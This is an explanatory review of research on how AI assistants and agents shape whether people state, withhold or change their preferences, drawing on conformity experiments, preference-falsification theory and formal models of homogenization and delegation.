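# How AI decision-making affects people's expression of their own preferences

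## What is it to express a preference, and how could AI suppress it?

*Preference expression* means making a wish known, in words or by a choice, so that it can affect a decision, as when people order from a menu, vote, or tell a doctor which treatment they would rather have. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has a part in many such decisions. Recommender systems rank films and products, chat assistants give advice, and AI agents book and buy for their users. People who deal with these systems may leave a wish unsaid, word it to suit the system, or end up wanting something else. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied parts of this problem, mostly under other names. Much of their evidence concerns judgments and opinions, such as which of two lines is longer or which policy is better, and less concerns tastes, such as what to eat.

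Suppose Dana asks an assistant on her phone to book dinner for two on Friday. She would like Thai food. The assistant proposes an Italian restaurant with a table at seven, and Dana says that's fine. There are four steps between her appetite and the booking. She forms a preference when she comes to want Thai food in particular. She holds it if she still wants Thai food after seeing the Italian proposal. She states it if she tells the assistant. It counts if what she said affects where she eats.

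An AI system can interfere at any of these steps. If the proposal makes Dana want Italian food, she has undergone a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants as distinct from what she says she wants. If she still wants Thai food but keeps quiet or claims to want Italian, that is *suppression*, provided that she would have spoken up without the AI. This condition excludes the many people who would also keep quiet with a friend. If Dana asks for Thai food and the assistant books the Italian restaurant anyway, she has expressed her preference, but it did not affect the booking.

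Some arrangements let a decision go through without the person stating a preference. A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, as when the assistant books a table at the Italian restaurant unless Dana objects within five minutes. Under *delegation*, she hands the choice to an AI agent that acts without asking her about each step. Either way, the booking looks like her choice, though she may never have stated or even formed a preference about that restaurant.

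### Does the wish exist before anyone asks?

A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants, and a *revealed preference* is what her choices imply she wants. Dana said that Italian was fine and then ate Italian food, so both measures wrongly indicate that she prefers Italian. Dana already had a preference, which both measures missed, but sometimes a person has no settled wish until she answers or chooses. A preference formed this way is a *constructed preference*, and the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, that such preferences are common.

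Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the experiments behind this view on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Participants chose between two bets. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and participants split about evenly between them. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88 percent put the higher price on the long shot, including 87 percent of those who had chosen the safe bet.

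Neither bet is correct, so choosing between them is a matter of taste, not judgment, and a participant's apparent taste depends on which question is asked. Slovic's explanation is that people who have to name a price pay more attention to the winnings, because prices and winnings are both sums of money. When he and his colleagues replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

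People can have preferences before anyone asks about them. Slovic's claim that people form their preferences when asked covers only options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and he reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has eaten Thai food every Friday for ten years has a preference that an assistant could suppress, but someone who faces a list of pension funds for the first time may have none. In that case, the way the assistant puts the question helps to form her preference, for better or worse, rather than suppressing an existing one.

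### Falsification with nobody watching

The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known theory of why people misstate their wishes. In a book passage reproduced in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he takes a person's private preference to be whatever he would say if he felt no social pressure. *Preference falsification* means conveying a different preference to other people. Kuran's earlier paper, *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), models citizens who must publicly choose which policy to support. Each weighs his private preference, the social pressure on him, and the value he puts on his own integrity, and he falsifies his preference when he gains more than he loses by doing so. A policy that few people want in private can therefore win strong public support.

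Loren Lomasky's review *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which shares its title with Kuran's book, gives the example of a guest who assures his boss that the dinner party is delightful. Lomasky also describes two disadvantages of falsifying a preference. People tend to find dissembling distasteful, and a wish that nobody hears does nothing to get them what they want, so a diner who wants pancakes but asks for eggs will get eggs.

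This may happen even when Dana is alone in a kitchen with a booking assistant, although Kuran's definitions seem to rule it out. His 1987 paper treats the secret ballot as the place where people reveal their private preferences, and typing to software alone is more like voting in a booth than talking at a dinner party. But Dana may still have an audience. A company can keep and read what its users type, and Dana's companion will see the booking. An imagined audience might also be enough. *The ever‐shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory* (1998), a review essay on Kuran's book, describes people as responding to "real or imagined social pressures". People may also treat the machine itself as someone to be polite to.

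Reeves and Nass (1996) reported that people rated a computer's performance more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. In the first experiment in *Are People Polite to Computers* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), 30 people did a task on a computer and then assessed the computer on that machine, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine were more positive. These ratings measured judgments of performance rather than wishes, and later evidence is mixed. A conceptual replication with robots failed (Leichtmann and Nitsch, 2020). The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer treat computers as social actors, while people aged 43 to 51 still do. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to defer to or appease a "human" interviewer than a computer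 one. Social pressure from a machine alone is therefore probably weak, and for some people absent.

Lomasky objects to Kuran that people disguise their wishes even without any pressure, whether to amuse, to seem unconventional, or for the listener's own good. Effort can also suppress preferences, since explaining oneself to an AI takes time. A person who leaves a wish unsaid because typing it out is a chore has not falsified her preference in Kuran's sense, but the decision still leaves her wish out.

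### Going along for information or for approval

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons for agreeing with other people. *Informational conformity* means going along with others because they may know better. *Normative conformity* means going along to gain approval or avoid disapproval. The two usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them in their experiment.

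In an easy task, 101 students in New York had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. On 24 trials, everyone else appeared to give the same wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others averaged 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. Students behind partitions, who answered by pressing a button, still averaged 5.92. When the experimenters told students behind partitions that the most accurate groups would win theater tickets, the average rose to 12.47, and nearly half of these students mentioned a feeling of obligation to the others.

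People who judge such lines alone make hardly any errors, so Deutsch and Gerard inferred that much of the influence that remained behind the partitions was informational. This inference is a little shaky, because many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. In the same paper, Deutsch and Gerard thought that a "measuring or computing machine" could influence a person's judgment, but hardly in the normative way. Later experiments on conformity to machines have tested this guess.

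People have less reason for informational conformity about tastes than about the length of a line, which has a correct answer. An assistant may have good information that the Thai restaurant has gone downhill, and it may even predict from past bookings what Dana will enjoy. But it has no better access than she does to what she feels like eating tonight.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Dana accepted the Italian table. At least four different histories could end in that acceptance.

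| Outcome | Private wish before | What Dana tells the assistant | Private wish after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Thai | Nothing about food; she lets the booking stand | Thai |
| Misstatement | Thai | That Italian is what she wants | Thai |
| Real change of mind | Thai | That Italian is what she wants | Italian |
| Sensible agreement with good advice | Thai | That Italian is the better plan | Thai, if it were possible |

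Suppression takes two forms, silence and misstatement. A real change of mind is a preference shift. In sensible agreement, Dana's taste doesn't change. She agrees to Italian food because she has learned a fact, such as that the Thai kitchen closes at six, and she would go back to Thai if that turned out to be false. If she had really changed her mind, she would want Italian even then.

The share of people who follow an AI's advice is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of suppression because people follow advice for different reasons. Suppose an AI suggests Italian food to 100 diners and 80 accept. Perhaps 50 of them already wanted Italian. The other 30 may have kept quiet about wanting something else, misstated what they wanted, changed their minds, or learned something about the restaurant's kitchen, and the count would be 80 whatever the mix. Observing another 100 diners who get no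 suggestion would help somewhat. If 50 of them ask for Italian, the suggestion changed the responses of about 30 people in the first group, but it could have changed what they wanted or only what they said.

### An experiment that would separate them

To tell whether an AI assistant suppresses a preference or changes it, researchers would have to ask each participant in private what she wants, both before and after she talks to the assistant. Neither the AI nor its operator should be able to see her first answer. The researchers then randomly assign the assistant to propose something that matches her wish, something that conflicts with it, or nothing. She replies to the assistant, preferably with a real booking at stake. Afterwards, she reports in private what she wants now and what she would want if the assistant's facts were wrong.

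Suppose a participant says privately, both before and after booking with an AI assistant, that she wants Thai food and would have it on Friday if she could. If she accepts Italian during the booking without mentioning this, she has withheld a preference. Finding out whether the AI caused this requires a comparison group that makes the same booking on an ordinary form. If 25 in 100 people withhold a preference with the assistant and 10 in 100 do so with the form, the assistant accounts for the difference of 15 in 100. Asking privately a second time identifies people who really changed their minds, and there may be many of them. According to *Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, so that people come to believe what they say.

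Asking people privately first can itself affect the preferences they hold and express. Behind the partitions, students who first wrote their own answer on a pad, which they wiped clean after each trial, made 3.90 errors on average, compared with 5.92 for those who did not. Students who wrote their answers on paper and did not erase them made only 1.37. Writing a view down evidently helps a person hold it, so an experiment that opens with a private question will probably find less suppression than occurs in ordinary life. Where preferences are constructed, the question may also create the preference it is meant to record. The design therefore needs another group that is not asked beforehand. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the other participants' first answers give a fair estimate of what this group wanted, though only in aggregate.

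Researchers have compared what people say in private with what they say to human audiences. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* describes a study by Luca Braghieri in which concern for social image made public statements of political views up to 50 percent less informative. Econlib reports that in 1,452 confidential interviews, 88 percent of students admitted having pretended at some point to hold more progressive views than they did. This is weaker evidence than Braghieri's because it relies on memory and counts students who pretended even once. Both studies measured opinions rather than tastes.

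### "I don't care, you choose"

Research on choosing restaurants provides a human baseline for how people express their tastes. *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner* (2020) finds that people who ask that question would like an answer, while those who reply tend to say "anywhere". The pattern extends to films and museums, according to the American Marketing Association's *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner* (2021), and weakens when the person asking has a strong preference and doesn't mind hearing none. The motives are mostly kind, and people think they are making the other person's life easier. "We want to be nice or we really don't care that much," the researcher Alixandra Barasch explains in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Should We See Barbie or Oppenheimer* (2023).

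*You Must Have a Preference* (Kim, Zwebner and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies of hypothetical and real joint decisions. Listeners who heard "I have no preference" inferred that the speaker did have one and was hiding it. They found the decision harder and liked the speaker less. They also guessed that the hidden preference differed from their own, so they chose an option they liked less, and enjoyed it less. Speakers did not foresee these effects.

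In *Why Declaring Your Dinner Choice Matters*, the researchers told Lanzrath and Holz that closeness made no difference to these effects, although they had not studied real couples and friends, whom they would still like to recruit. They suggest that people who are truly indifferent rule something out, which narrows the choice and reveals a little about their preferences. A poster by Wang (2024) similarly reports that partners had an easier decision when someone rejected an unpopular option than when they claimed to have no preference.

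It is uncertain how much of this carries over to an assistant. The listener has trouble because they suspect a hidden wish and try to serve it. If a booking system takes "anything is fine" at face value, Dana gets whatever it ranks first. Kim and colleagues also measured what listeners infer, not how often speakers really had a wish to hide, which would be the figure to compare with the one for an AI.

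## Why would someone choose not to tell an AI what they want?

Dana might tell her assistant that anything is fine because explaining what she wants takes effort, and a better result may not be worth it. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this choice mathematically. The people in the model feel no social pressure, know exactly what they want and understand the AI perfectly, yet many of them still tell it nothing, and the things they produce become more alike. The model concerns tastes, such as how long or formal a text should be, in tasks that the user and the AI can both do competently. Because it is purely theoretical, it can show that silence may be reasonable but not how common it is.

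### The price of explaining

Suppose Dana wants an AI to write the invitation to Friday's dinner and cares only about how formal it sounds. Her preference is a number, θ, with higher values meaning more formal. Preferences across the population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The AI learned this distribution in training and uses it as its *prior*, its expectation before Dana says anything about herself. If she gives no details, she gets the default output, an invitation of average formality.

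Dana can also describe what she wants. Her message, s, equals her true preference plus random noise with variance v. A hasty prompt carries a lot of noise, and she can reduce it with a longer prompt, examples or edits to the draft. The AI combines the message with its prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an expectation on new evidence:

output = [σ² / (σ² + v)] × s + [v / (σ² + v)] × μ

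The noisier the message, the closer the output comes to the population average. Dana picks the v that minimizes her expected loss:

loss = E[(output − θ)²] + λ × ½ ln(1 + σ²/v)

The first term is the fidelity error, the expected squared distance between what Dana gets and what she wants. The second is the effort of communicating. The logarithm measures how much information her message carries about her preference. It is zero when the message is pure noise and grows without limit as the message becomes exact. The weight on this information, λ, is high when Dana is in a hurry or the interface is clumsy, and low when she cares a great deal about the tone. She can also write the invitation herself, which gets her exactly what she wants at a fixed loss, Γ. She does this whenever Γ is lower than the smallest loss she could reach with the AI.

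For example, if preferences have mean 0 and variance 1, and every message carries noise of variance 1, the AI gives equal weight to the message and the population mean, so its best guess is half the message. A person whose preference is 2 gets an output of 1 on average. Messages have a variance of 2 across the population (1 from preferences and 1 from noise). Halving them divides that variance by four, so the outputs have a variance of 0.5, half that of the preferences, even though everyone stated a preference. Such a fall in the variety of choices or outputs across people is called *homogenization*.

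### Who stays silent

In the full model, people choose how much to say. The table applies Castro and colleagues' formulas to five people, again with mean 0 and variance 1, and with λ = 1 and Γ = 1.4.

| Preference | What the person does | Average output | Fidelity error | Communication cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Says nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Says nothing | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
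| 1.5 | Explains | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2 | Explains in more detail | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Works alone | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |

With these costs, the roughly 61 percent of people whose preferences are within 0.87 standard deviations of the average tell the AI nothing about what they want. People further from the average explain their preferences, in more detail the more unusual they are. Only those beyond about 4 standard deviations, some 1 in 20,000, do the work without the AI.

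Total loss rises with distance from the average, so people with unusual tastes get the least out of the AI. But the gap between what a person wants and what the AI produces is largest for people whose tastes are only moderately unusual. The person at 0.85 accepts the default and gets 0, while the person at 2 explains her preference and gets 1.57 on average. Castro and colleagues describe people like the first as the ones who "lose their voice" the most. The default ignores what they wanted, but it is just good enough for them to keep.

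This silence counts as suppression, because without the AI these people would have written the invitation to their own taste, but it does not make them worse off. Without the AI, everyone would have had a loss of 1.40, and the person at 0.85 now has a loss of 0.72. She gives up some of her style to save time, and by her own standards she is better off. Any harm comes from the effect on everyone else when many people make the same choice.

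### A shared default becomes a shared bias

Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, and that the gap widens as explaining one's preferences takes more effort. If the AI's prior is off-center, outputs also shift toward it. In the simple illustration, suppose the prior centers on 0.5 while people's preferences still center on 0. The output is now half the message plus 0.25, so the average output is 0.25, which is half of the AI's bias.

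When people choose how much to tell an AI, those who say nothing take on its full bias, while those who explain what they want correct part of it. Society's bias never exceeds the AI's. It approaches zero as either explaining or working alone becomes effortless, and approaches the AI's full bias as both become very laborious. A small bias is hard to notice because it moves the AI's default closer to what nearly half of users want and further from what the rest want, so average satisfaction barely changes. A company that monitors only user satisfaction would get little warning.

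An AI's prior can also be too narrow, for example because its developers filtered unusual views out of the training data. If the prior in the illustration has a variance of 0.5, the AI gives a message a weight of only one third, and the person at 2 gets 0.67 instead of 1. People with common tastes gain almost nothing from this, since most of them accept the default anyway. In the model, when everyone uses the AI, a prior somewhat wider than the population's distribution of preferences serves people better than an accurate one.

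These effects get worse if developers train each new AI on the outputs of the last. In the simple illustration, the variance of outputs falls from 0.5 in the first round to 0.22 in the second and 0.07 in the third, and the person at 2 gets 1, then 0.67, then 0.36. When people can adjust their messages, all outputs eventually become identical if no preference lies beyond some limit. With a normal distribution, which has no such limit, this can't happen in a finite number of rounds. Castro and colleagues believe that the variance still shrinks towards zero, but have not proved it.

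People who work without the AI help keep outputs varied. If Γ is finite, the variance of outputs never falls below some positive level, because the people whom the AI serves worst eventually stop using it and their own work goes into the next round of training data. Fresh human data can also preserve variety, but how much depends on whose data it is. In one simulation, content from the most unusual 1 percent of people kept the variance at 0.57, while content from the most typical 50 percent kept it at only 0.05.

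When interacting with an AI takes less effort, people say more, outputs vary more, and the AI's bias has less effect. The gain is limited, though. If λ in the table falls from 1 to 0.25, the share of people who say nothing drops only from 61 to about 46 percent, because someone whose taste is close to the default has little to gain from even a short explanation. Making messages easier to write also doesn't help once the AI has trained on its own outputs until its prior is a single point, because it then gives messages no weight.

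### Misjudging what the AI will do

People in this model know what they will get if they say nothing, but real users may not. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), which presents a tool for writing with AI, argues that current interfaces hide a model's default tendencies. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) measured how well people can predict an AI's choices. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices with real money at stake, most of which depended on how risk-tolerant, patient or generous they were. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average when acting for a busy human user, earning a bonus if they came close. The chatbot was GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model.

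In one problem, participants could give some of their 100 tokens to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In another, they could bet up to 100 tokens, with a 35 percent chance of getting back three times the stake and a 65 percent chance of losing it. They bet 32 and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but it bet 12. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. He and colleagues call this *anthropomorphic projection*, the belief that an AI's choices resemble people's choices more than they actually do.

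Participants also showed *self-projection*, the belief that an AI's choices resemble one's own in particular. For every extra token that a participant gave to the stranger, she predicted that the AI would give about a third of a token more. This link appeared in every problem, with slopes from 0.15 to 0.49. It also appeared in a tenth problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. Frequent AI users projected about as much as people who rarely used it. In a follow-up, 300 new participants projected onto other people to a similar degree, although their average predictions were more accurate.

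Everyone was predicting the same number, so their different tastes gave them no good reason to disagree about it, except that someone who knows little about an AI may sensibly treat her own choice as evidence of what people in general want, and so of what the AI has learned. Newer models may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection is the more likely of the two to last, because it can arise whenever people with different tastes predict the same output.

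### Delegating too much and saying too little

In a second model, He and colleagues worked out how these mistakes would affect delegation. A person faces a decision in which the best choice depends on both the facts and her taste. She can pay to look into the facts, choose without looking, or delegate to an AI that knows the facts but chooses for the average person. Suppose that her expected loss from choosing without looking is 1. If her taste is 1.5 away from the average, her loss from delegating is 1.5², or 2.25. But if she believes that the AI's choice lies 40 percent of the way from the average to her own taste, she expects to lose only 0.9², or 0.81. So she delegates whenever looking into the facts would cost more than 0.81, even though choosing without looking would have been better.

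Someone whose taste is at 1.7 makes the same mistake but expects to lose 1.04, so she doesn't delegate. She ends up better off than the person at 1.5, although her taste is more unusual. Anthropomorphic projection can also leave people worse off when an AI improves. A person who underestimates an AI's bias may think a very biased AI is too poor to use. She may then start delegating when the AI improves a little, even though it is still worse than her own uninformed choice.

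Combining the two models illustrates how the same belief could lead people to explain too little. In the table, a person stays silent if the default is within 0.87 of her taste. If people think the default is 40 percent closer to their taste than it is, they stay silent up to a true distance of 1.44, and the share who stay silent rises from 61 to 85 percent. A person at 1.4 then suffers a loss of 1.96. Her loss would have been 0.99 if she had explained her taste and 1.40 if she had written the invitation herself. The AI has made her worse off than working without it, which cannot happen to the well-informed people in Castro and colleagues' model.

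He and colleagues measured predictions, not how much people explain, so this last step is conjecture. Dana can also read the invitation before she sends it, and if it is far too stiff, she will correct her belief. The mistake should do more damage when an agent acts without showing her the result first.

Two other experiments suggest that people act on such beliefs and are slow to revise them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants could delegate to an agent that had learned from their choices or to one that followed their written instructions. 82 percent picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who saw new evidence of an AI's accuracy changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. That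 experiment tested judgments of accuracy rather than tastes.

### When the wish is unsettled

Castro and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed preference, θ. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, studied home energy, a subject on which people often have no settled view. He helped 12 people in the United Kingdom build AI agents to represent their preferences. Participants corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own and revised the description where the answers differed. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

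On new scenarios that mixed household preferences with opinions on policy, the agents matched their owners unevenly. The agents never answered "neither", though their owners sometimes did. The agents' answers also varied less than their owners' did, as earlier research on using AI to simulate people's responses had found. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own. One supported a condition on cheap energy tariffs partly because it might stop people sitting in front of the television all day. After reading the agent's answer, which stressed how hard it is for poor households to shift their energy use, this participant said the agent had captured "everything that I would want".

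The sample is tiny, and Fell points out that people's own later answers are not a stable standard for judging the agents. Still, the case exposes a gap in the model. If a person adopts the AI's output as her own preference, the fidelity error falls to zero and she will report that the AI served her well, even though she first said she wanted something different. Castro and colleagues let the AI's prior change from round to round but keep people's tastes fixed. They acknowledge that exposure to AI output could change those tastes and reduce variety further.

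Even people who know exactly what they want may be unable to convey it to an AI. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) shows this by giving people a target image and asking them to steer a model towards it. This difficulty with prompts would make explaining a preference take more effort for everyone.

### An AI that asks or remembers

The AI in Castro and colleagues' model waits for the user to speak, but many chatbots now ask questions. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models an AI that must decide how many questions to ask. A user has n yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to include each of ten activities in a travel plan. She belongs to one of two types, such as luxury or budget travelers, and her preference on each activity differs from her type's with probability p. The AI asks about k activities and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong,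 her utility is n − k − B, so each question and each wrong guess lowers her utility by one.

Suppose there are ten activities, p is 0.1 and the two types are equally common. If the AI asks no questions, it guesses five activities wrong on average, and utility is 5. A single question usually reveals the user's type and raises utility to about 7.4. Now suppose that 90 percent of travelers are the luxury type. An AI that asks nothing and plans for luxury gets an average utility of 8.2, and asking one question would lower it to about 7.4. An AI that maximizes average utility therefore asks nothing, which gives luxury travelers a utility of 9 and budget travelers a utility of 1.

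Here the small minority loses most, whereas in Castro and colleagues' model the output is furthest from what people in between want. The difference comes from who controls the conversation. A budget traveler who can mention money or plan the trip herself will do so if the default is bad enough, but one who can only answer questions depends on the AI to ask. If the AI asks nothing, it also gives every traveler the same plan, so outputs become uniform in the features people left unsaid.

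Park and colleagues also tested the trade-off on real tastes, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. When each question counted as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess, asking four questions gave the best average result. When they put much more weight on the people the AI served worst, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten.

An AI with memory would spare people from explaining the same thing twice. In Castro and colleagues' model, a user loses nothing by staying silent if her preference is exactly at the center of the AI's prior, and an AI that remembers her can move that center towards her. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) argues that such individual priors counteract homogenization, but its evidence is indirect. Campaigns averaged 31.8 on its creativity score when an AI produced them alone, 53.7 when people made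 them with a generic AI, and 52.3 when people made them with a personalized AI, so personalization made no clear difference on this measure.

A stored preference can also be out of date. If Dana's last five invitations were formal and this one is for an old friend, the remembered default may be further from what she wants than the population average. Self-projection may also persist when an AI has memory. He and colleagues allow for an AI that knows something about its user by defining θ as whatever personalization doesn't capture. Dana can still overestimate how well the assistant knows what is left, including what she feels like eating this Friday.

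## Do people conform to machines as they conform to other people?

In Castro and colleagues' model, people keep their wishes to themselves without feeling any social pressure. People might also feel such pressure from machines. Psychologists have tested for social pressure mostly with a 1950s experiment in which people judge the lengths of lines. The majority first consisted of human actors, and later of robots and computers. In recent experiments, several chat agents disagree with a person. Most of this research measured judgments, some measured opinions or moral values, and hardly any measured tastes.

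### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch used the same kind of line task as Deutsch and Gerard. He seated one real participant among a group of actors, who answered aloud first. On 12 of the 18 trials, the actors all named the same wrong line. The task was easy enough that when 37 other people wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, they were wrong less than 0.7 percent of the time, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

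Participants who sat with the actors followed them on about a third of those 12 trials. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) gives 32 percent, from Asch's 1951 report, and *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) gives 37 percent, from his 1956 report. A quarter of the participants in the 1951 report never followed the actors.

These figures show how often people say something in company that they would not say alone. Because the right answer is obvious, the experimenter knows what a participant sees without asking her, which isn't possible in experiments on tastes. But the figures don't show what she privately concludes. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) summarizes Asch's interviews with his participants. A few had noticed no influence, but more knew they had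 changed their answers or had begun to doubt their own eyes.

Conformity depends heavily on the setting. According to Vollmer and colleagues, it drops sharply if a single actor disagrees with the others, and people who write their answers down privately tend to resist the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of the experiment in which public conformity was 58 percent when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8 percent when it belonged to another. People may well see robots as an even more distant group. Conformity among adults has also declined since the 1950s, so a modern experiment with machines needs to include a human majority for comparison.

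### Robots in place of the actors

In *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter et al., 2014), participants judged lines and gave the past tense of verbs alongside either human or robot peers. They conformed to the humans but not to the robots. Five of the same six researchers later published detailed figures from a matching design in a paper led by Beckner. They dressed four humanoid robots in different outfits and gave them the recorded voices of the actors who played the human peers. Of 78 students, 23 sat with the actors, 19 sat with the robots and 36 worked alone.

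On the easy lines, students made errors 2 percent of the time alone and 1 percent with the robots. In the verb task, the actors or robots always used the regular ending, even when that produced errors such as "runned". For verbs that have only an irregular past tense, students gave a regular form 6 percent of the time alone, 11 percent with robots and 27 percent with people. For verbs with two accepted forms, such as "dived" and "dove", the choice is close to a matter of taste, and students chose the regular form 39, 43 and 59 percent of the time, respectively. The robots' effect was not statistically significant, but a group of 19 is too small to rule out a weak effect.

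Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's line task with 60 adults. Twenty worked alone, twenty sat with three human actors, and twenty sat with three robots, each 58 centimeters tall. Adults who sat with the actors made significantly more errors than those who worked alone, and 83 percent of their wrong answers matched the actors'. Adults who sat with the robots were as accurate as those who worked alone.

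Children responded differently in a second experiment, which had 43 participants aged 7 to 9. Those who worked alone were right 87 percent of the time, and those who sat with the robots were right 75 percent of the time (Euronews, 2018). About three quarters of the wrong answers on the critical trials matched the robots'. Distraction can't explain the lower score, because the children did no worse on trials where the robots answered correctly. But Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human peers, so they could not tell whether robots influence children as much as other children do. They also point out that an adult had brought the robots into the room, and that the children may have been deferring to her authority.

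In another line-judging experiment, people conformed at a low rate whether they worked alongside humans, robots or computers, so the gap between humans and machines is not always clear. The difficulty of the task significantly affected conformity. Hertz, Shaw and colleagues (2019) also note in *Mixing It Up* that groups of machines had induced conformity in earlier studies, though only under certain circumstances.

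### When the right answer is not obvious

Salomons and colleagues suspected that earlier robots had failed to influence adults because their answers were plainly wrong. They had 30 people each play a card game with three small, snowman-shaped robots. In each round, the players saw a word, such as "irony", and picked which of six drawings fitted it best. In 6 of the 20 rounds, the robots all picked the same drawing, which was a reasonable choice but different from the participant's. Half of the participants saw how many players had picked each drawing before giving a final answer, and they switched to the robots' drawing in 29 percent of these rounds. The other half, who could not see the other players' first choices, switched in 6 percent.

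Salomons and colleagues describe the 29 percent conformity rate in their robot experiment as similar to the 37 percent Asch found with human groups. But none of their participants faced a human majority. The experiment therefore shows that people conform to robots on this kind of task, but it doesn't establish that they conform to robots and humans equally.

Several details suggest that this was mostly informational conformity rather than a wish for approval. For the word "control", every participant picked a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. After a switch that proved right, participants switched again in the next such round 55 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent after a switch that proved wrong. These percentages come from only about 26 switches, but they are what we would expect if participants were trying to learn how good the robots were. Asked why they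 had changed their answers, 69 percent of those who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers. None mentioned peer pressure, although on a rating scale they reported feeling more of it than the control group did.

However, people's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence. A third of the control group also said they had changed answers because of the robots, even though they had never seen the robots' first choices.

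At the end of each round, a fourth robot announced which drawing was correct. Participants picking the best drawing for "irony" were therefore trying to guess the robot's answer, not simply expressing their taste. For all they knew, the other players were better at guessing it.

### Several chat agents against one person

The robots in these experiments did not give reasons, but chat agents can. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70 percent of the time, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the advisers' explanations. Participants predicted whether a stranger earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. They answered, read the advice and answered again.

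People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, as in Asch's experiments. Presenting the advisers in a more human way did not increase conformity on average, which is some evidence that people were not seeking the advisers' approval. All three tasks had correct answers. Even the dating task asked people about someone else's taste rather than their own, and the data showed what that person had wanted.

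*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared conformity on questions of fact and questions of value. Each of the 127 participants discussed a factual claim and a question of values, such as a policy preference, in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, the two supporters switched to the opposing side one after the other. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of four rounds.

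Opinions on factual claims moved fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with the participant. Opinions on questions of values moved about 7 points less on average than opinions on factual claims did, and the differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent. This measure counts movement in either direction, and some participants moved away from the agents. These participants took repetitive or scripted replies as a sign of coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly.

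Lee and Lee attribute the effect of a united majority to the pattern of agreement, regardless of what the majority says. Their design can't fully establish this, because a participant with three opponents also reads more arguments against her view than a participant with one, and those arguments might change her mind. The same problem arises outside the laboratory, where three agents built on the same language model can look like three independent opinions.

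Tsuchiya and Baba describe earlier research on social issues in which people treated AI as a search or computing tool and did not take agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability. They suggest that people may respond differently when a question has a correct answer. People's beliefs about whether a partner is human also matter. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people exchanged expressions with human and AI partners over many rounds. Afterwards, they reviewed a sample of these exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been human, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's expression. They were less willing to adopt expressions they believed an AI had produced, and more willing to adopt those close to the group's norm. The agents had the most influence when they agreed with one another from the start and kept to the same expressions.

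### Said aloud or believed in private?

If people conform only to win approval, they should go back to their own answer once nobody is listening. People do conform less in Asch's line task when they write their answers privately. The robot experiments described here give less direct evidence, because participants never judged the same items again in private after the robots had gone. Vollmer's adults had to contradict the robots aloud, with an experimenter in the room, and did so without apparent difficulty. A strong wish for the robots' approval would have shown up there.

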